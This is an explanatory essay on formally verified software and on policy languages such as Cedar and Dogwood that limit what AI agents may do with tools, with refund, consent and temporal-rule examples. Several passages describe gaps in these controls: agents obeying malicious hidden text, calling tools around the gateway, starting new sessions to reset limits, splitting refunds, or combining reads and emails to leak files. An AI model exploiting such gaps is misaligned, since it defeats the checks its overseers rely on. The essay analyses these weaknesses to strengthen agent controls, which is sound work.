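A logical proof can cover far more cases than a model checker can visit, but until recently experts had to write most such proofs by hand. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

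Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them to trust them, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a language model that makes a mistake then only has to try again. Proofs are taking less effort in mathematics too. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days.

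EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the software proofs, which show that 239 test programs built from the libraries exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, far too many to test individually. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the processor and the operating system.

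An ethical property is usually harder to state than "no memory error" because it concerns the world outside the computer. "No memory error" concerns only the computer's state and means the same for an image decoder as for a spreadsheet. Dennis and colleagues point out that even "do not harm people" needs a separate translation for each phase of a flight, because moving ten metres to the left may be harmless in the air and dangerous on the ground. People also disagree about which property is right. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* argues that some dilemmas have no agreed solution, so collecting the values of those affected is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct.

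If proofs took less work to produce, they could still help a hospital check the part of its controller that is easy to specify. The written rules already state which actions the controller must block, so an AI could try to prove that the compiled program blocks them for every possible input. The hospital would still have to find out by other means whether the robot can detect that a ward is in quiet hours.

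## Machine-checked permission policies for AI agents

Amazon's open-source language Cedar restricts what rules can express so that a computer can check their effect on every possible request. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, uses Cedar to control AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a customer database or a payment system. Cedar's access rules specify who may do what to which resource. They are not a moral theory and include no duties or ranking of harms.

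Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore has been on general release since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call before the tool runs. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the check is placed there because a language model can make mistakes or obey malicious text hidden in the data it reads, so it should not enforce its own limits. The gateway controls only the calls that pass through it, so it would not check calls an agent made over a direct connection to the payment system.

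### One refund request

A Cedar policy is a single rule with an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that can limit it to certain users, actions and resources, and optional conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, regardless of the order of the rules. It therefore denies by default, which means it requires strong permission, and one applicable forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules.

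AWS gives an example with two rules for an online shop:

1. Permit a refund if the amount is less than $500.
2. Forbid a refund if the order is more than 90 days old.

Suppose an agent requests a refund of $320 for an order from 120 days ago. Rule 1, a permit rule, applies because 320 is less than 500. Rule 2 also applies because 120 is more than 90, and because it is a forbid rule, Cedar denies the request. If the order were 30 days old, only rule 1 would apply and Cedar would allow the refund. If the agent asked for $700 on the same recent order, neither rule would apply, and Cedar would deny the request by default.

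Missing data can produce a worse result because, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. If a request contains no order date, rule 2 causes an error, and rule 1 then allows the refund. Cedar's validator can catch such mistakes by comparing the rules with a schema, which lists the data that each kind of request contains. If the date is optional, the validator rejects any rule that uses it without first checking that it is present. But adding that check to rule 2, to get "forbid if there is a date and it is more than 90 days ago", still lets undated requests through. The policy's author has to forbid those separately or make a recent date a condition of rule 1.

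Deciding one request takes little computation because Cedar only evaluates conditions in a fully described situation. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) report in *Cedar* that the time is generally linear and at worst quadratic. They compared Cedar with two other open-source systems, OpenFGA and Rego, on three sample applications. The table shows median times, in millionths of a second, for one of these applications, a model of file sharing in Google Drive.

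| Users, groups, documents and folders | Cedar | OpenFGA | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of each | 4 | 89 | 76 |
| 50 of each | 5 | 219 | 676 |

Across the three applications, Cedar was about 29 to 35 times as fast as OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego. Each figure comes from 100,000 random requests and excludes data loading time. Most of the researchers worked for AWS, and they note that the version of OpenFGA's data store they used is mainly for debugging and not optimised for speed.

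### Every possible request

A company that changes its rules also needs to know whether the new version permits anything the old one did not. In another example from AWS, a shop permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone then changes the exception so that it applies only if the order also has more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, so the shop now permits discounts on orders of 50 to 200 items that include a limited-edition product, even though the extra condition makes the rule look stricter.

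Let *q* be the number of items, and let *L* mean that the order includes a limited-edition product. The two versions permit a discount under these conditions:

- Old: *q* ≥ 50 and not *L*
- New: *q* ≥ 50 and not (*L* and *q* > 200)

To compare them, an analyser looks for a request that makes the new condition true and the old one false. Such a request must satisfy "*L* and 50 ≤ *q* ≤ 200", as an order for 73 limited-edition items does. The analyser then looks for a request that only the old version permits, but there is none, because *L* would have to be both true and false. The new version is therefore more permissive.

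Cedar uses an SMT solver for this search. An SMT solver is a program that tests logical formulas, like a SAT solver, but the formulas can contain numbers, text and sets as well as simple propositions. The solver can also find rules that have no effect. For example, a rule that permits refunds under $100 for gold customers has no effect if another rule forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers.

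In the worst case, analysis is much harder than deciding one request because it is at least as hard as SAT, as is detecting clashes between norms. But Cutler and colleagues found it fast on their three applications. They split each rule that listed several actions into one rule per action, then checked whether the permissions stayed the same. Translating the rules and solving the formulas took about 45 to 120 milliseconds when the split was correct, and 55 to 134 milliseconds when it was not.

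In 2024, the proof that this analysis is always correct had been worked out only on paper. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a later open-source release of the translator, with proofs written in the proof assistant Lean. They show that if the analysis finds no difference between two rule sets, there is none, and that any difference it reports is real. A separate program, written in Rust, decides live requests. Engineers test it against a Lean model on random inputs, and this testing had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024.

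### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar has no general loops, and its rules cannot store or change data. They can test whether a user belongs to a group, but they cannot define new relations recursively. Rego, which is based on Datalog, allows more general rules. No algorithm can always decide whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

Cedar lets groups contain other groups but forbids circular membership, so the condition "team A is in team B and team B is in team A" can never hold. A solver without this rule would report a situation that cannot occur. Engineers could add the general law "for every team, that team is not inside itself", but Cutler and colleagues explain that such "for every" statements make the problem undecidable.

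Their translator instead states the law only for the teams, users and other items that appear in the rules. In this example, it gives the solver two facts: neither A nor B is inside itself, and if A is in B, then A is also in everything that contains B. If each team were in the other, A would be inside itself, which contradicts the first fact, so the solver can reject the condition without reasoning about all teams.

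NVIDIA values this restriction too. It is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its system for running agents in isolation, and *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) lists decidable policy comparison among the reasons.

### Policies in first-order logic

Without such limits, it can be undecidable whether even a single request is permitted. In *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, Halpern and Weissman (2008) write each policy as "for all …, if *f*, then this person may (or may not) do this", where *f* can be any first-order formula. A request is permitted if the policies and the known facts logically imply the permission.

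Their undecidability proof needs only one policy, "if *f*, then Alice may open the file", where *f* does not mention permissions. Suppose no other facts are known. If *f* is false in some possible situation, the policy does not determine whether Alice may open the file in that situation. Alice's permission therefore follows from the policy if and only if *f* is true in every possible situation. No algorithm can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is true in every possible situation.

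| What the policies and facts may contain | Deciding one request |
|---|---|
| Both "for all" and "there exists", one inside the other | Undecidable |
| Only "for all", with functions such as "the supervisor of *x*" | Undecidable |
| Only "for all", without functions, and with a limit on how many things one relation can connect | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| The same without that limit | Complete for coNEXPTIME, the counterpart of NEXPTIME for "no" answers |

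When Cedar decides a request, it avoids this difficulty because the application supplies all the relevant data. Halpern and Weissman's policies must also work with partial information, so a program may have to consider every situation that fits the known facts.

Real policies seldom need the full language. Halpern and Weissman collected rules from libraries and government databases and found that they could write every one using only "for all". Even "Anyone accompanied by a librarian may enter the stacks" can be written without "there exists", as "for all *x* and *y*, if *y* is a librarian and accompanies *x*, then *x* may enter". They define a restricted language, Lithium, in which queries take low-order polynomial time. Unlike Cedar, Lithium distinguishes actions the rules forbid from actions they do not mention.

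### Rules that ask for confirmation

Cedar can only allow or deny a request. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a rule language that supports more responses and is designed for language-model agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. For example, if an agent starts a financial transaction and the amount exceeds a threshold, the system asks the user to confirm. A rule can also make the agent re-examine what it has done.

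The researchers implemented AgentSpec for agents that run code or act through a physical or simulated body, and for self-driving vehicles, and evaluated it on three datasets. Such tests can measure how often rules prevent unsafe behaviour in sample tasks. Cedar's analysis cannot measure this because it only determines what the rules permit, but it covers requests that nobody thought to test.

Asking the user helps when the rules cannot settle a case, but AWS warns that relying on this as the main control reduces the agent's autonomy and can lead to "approval fatigue".

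### Deciding whether a word applies

The main objection to these systems is that the hardest moral questions have to be answered before the rules can be applied. Suppose a hospital forbids an agent to share a patient's records without consent. The rule is simple, but something has to determine whether the patient consented. If the agent fills in the "consent" field itself, the gateway checks only the agent's claim.

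The refund rules have the same weakness. AWS distinguishes between data in a login token, which the language model cannot change, and data that the model enters in a tool call. The model can safely supply the refund amount, because the tool pays the same amount that the gateway checked. But in AWS's example the model also supplies the order date. If it enters the wrong date, Cedar may allow a refund that it should deny, unless the refund tool checks the date against the shop's records.

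A hospital can replace "consent" in a rule with something that its database records, such as a form signed in the past year, so that the gateway can apply the rule without relying on the agent. But a confused patient may sign the form, and a patient who clearly agrees may not have signed one. Hospitals already accept such substitutes for human staff, who can notice when a signature is poor evidence of consent. A gateway can't detect this unless its data include the patient's condition.

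"Harm" is harder to replace with a database entry, because whether a message harms someone depends on its meaning and on what the reader does. AWS currently uses a separate program to score content. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, rules can use scores for content safety or for signs of an attack on the model, which plain Cedar cannot do. A rule might block any message with a score above 0.8. The rule always gives the same answer for a given score, but the judgement about harm comes from the scoring program. If that program gives one harmful message in 50 a score below 0.8, the rule lets that message through, and no proof about the rule will reveal the mistake.

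The rules are still useful despite this objection. A limit on refunds, for example, can be enforced without a theory of harm, even if an attacker has taken over the agent.

### Harm spread over several calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so an agent that may refund up to $499 at a time can make ten such refunds and pay out $4,990.

AWS released an extension called Dogwood in August 2026 to address this problem. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood's rules can refer to earlier calls. They can test whether something happened within a period, count how often it happened, or add up amounts. The system looks up the answer in a log and passes it to Cedar as an extra fact.

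These temporal conditions make rules more expressive, but Cedar's analysis tools do not work on them, so a company can no longer prove that a change to such rules permits nothing new. Decisions can also take longer as the log grows.

The rules are easy to get wrong, too. InfoQ reports an example in which a company limits total transfers to $5,000 and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third.

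AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a rule that permits an agent to sell shares if someone approved a sale of the same number of the same shares within the past hour. The rule doesn't use up the approval, so after one approval to sell 100 shares, the agent could sell 100 shares repeatedly for an hour. A second rule would have to limit the number of sales.

The history also covers only one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and AWS warns that starting a new session restarts the count. An agent that could choose its own identifier could therefore make each refund in a new session. Each condition can look back at most 24 hours, so these rules cannot enforce a monthly limit by themselves.

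Some harms come from a combination of different calls. Reading a confidential file may be acceptable, and so may sending an email, but an agent that does both can leak the file. Dogwood can forbid an agent from sending outside messages after it has read confidential data. *Tether* (2026) describes a verified policy engine that keeps a security state across an agent's actions and tracks where file contents come from.

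Another approach is to search a company's rules in advance for combinations of access that could lead to unintended actions. AWS's new service Greenlight, which was in preview in early December, does this, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. No tool can find every such combination in every system, because the access-rights leak problem is undecidable in general, but a company's agents may have a small and fixed set of rights.

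Dogwood does not yet cover duties, or rules about what must eventually happen. It can require an approval before a sale, but it cannot require that a sale eventually follow an approval. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add support for duties.

### From English to rules

Few managers can write Cedar, so AWS lets them describe rules in English. A language model translates the description into Cedar, and the validator checks that the result refers to real tools and data. Cedar's analyser then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, and the system uses any errors to correct the translation. AWS writes that this process "significantly improves" accuracy, but gives no error rate.

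The checks catch some likely mistakes. If a manager wants refunds for "gold and platinum customers", the model may write that the customer's tier must be both gold and platinum. No customer meets this condition, so the analyser reports it. But if the model writes $5,000 instead of $500, none of these checks would find anything wrong, because the rule still refers to real data, permits some refunds and denies others.

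A policy written in English can also be ambiguous. Halpern and Weissman give the example "only librarians may edit the on-line catalog". This might only forbid everyone else to edit the catalog, or it might also permit all librarians to edit it. Both readings are valid rules, and only the person who wrote the sentence can say which one they meant.

A related AWS product compares a language model's answers with a formal policy. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) states that the quality of these results, too, depends on how well the policy is defined, and introduces tools for improving policies.

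To check translations more thoroughly, a company could have two people or models translate the same sentence independently, then use Cedar's analyser to look for a request on which the results differ. If only one translation allowed a $3,000 refund, a manager who cannot read Cedar could still say whether the shop should pay it. This method would miss mistakes that both translations share, and it would not work for temporal conditions, which the analyser does not support. For those, AWS offers a mode that records whether a rule would allow each request without enforcing the result, so the company can look for mistakes in real traffic before it turns the rule on.
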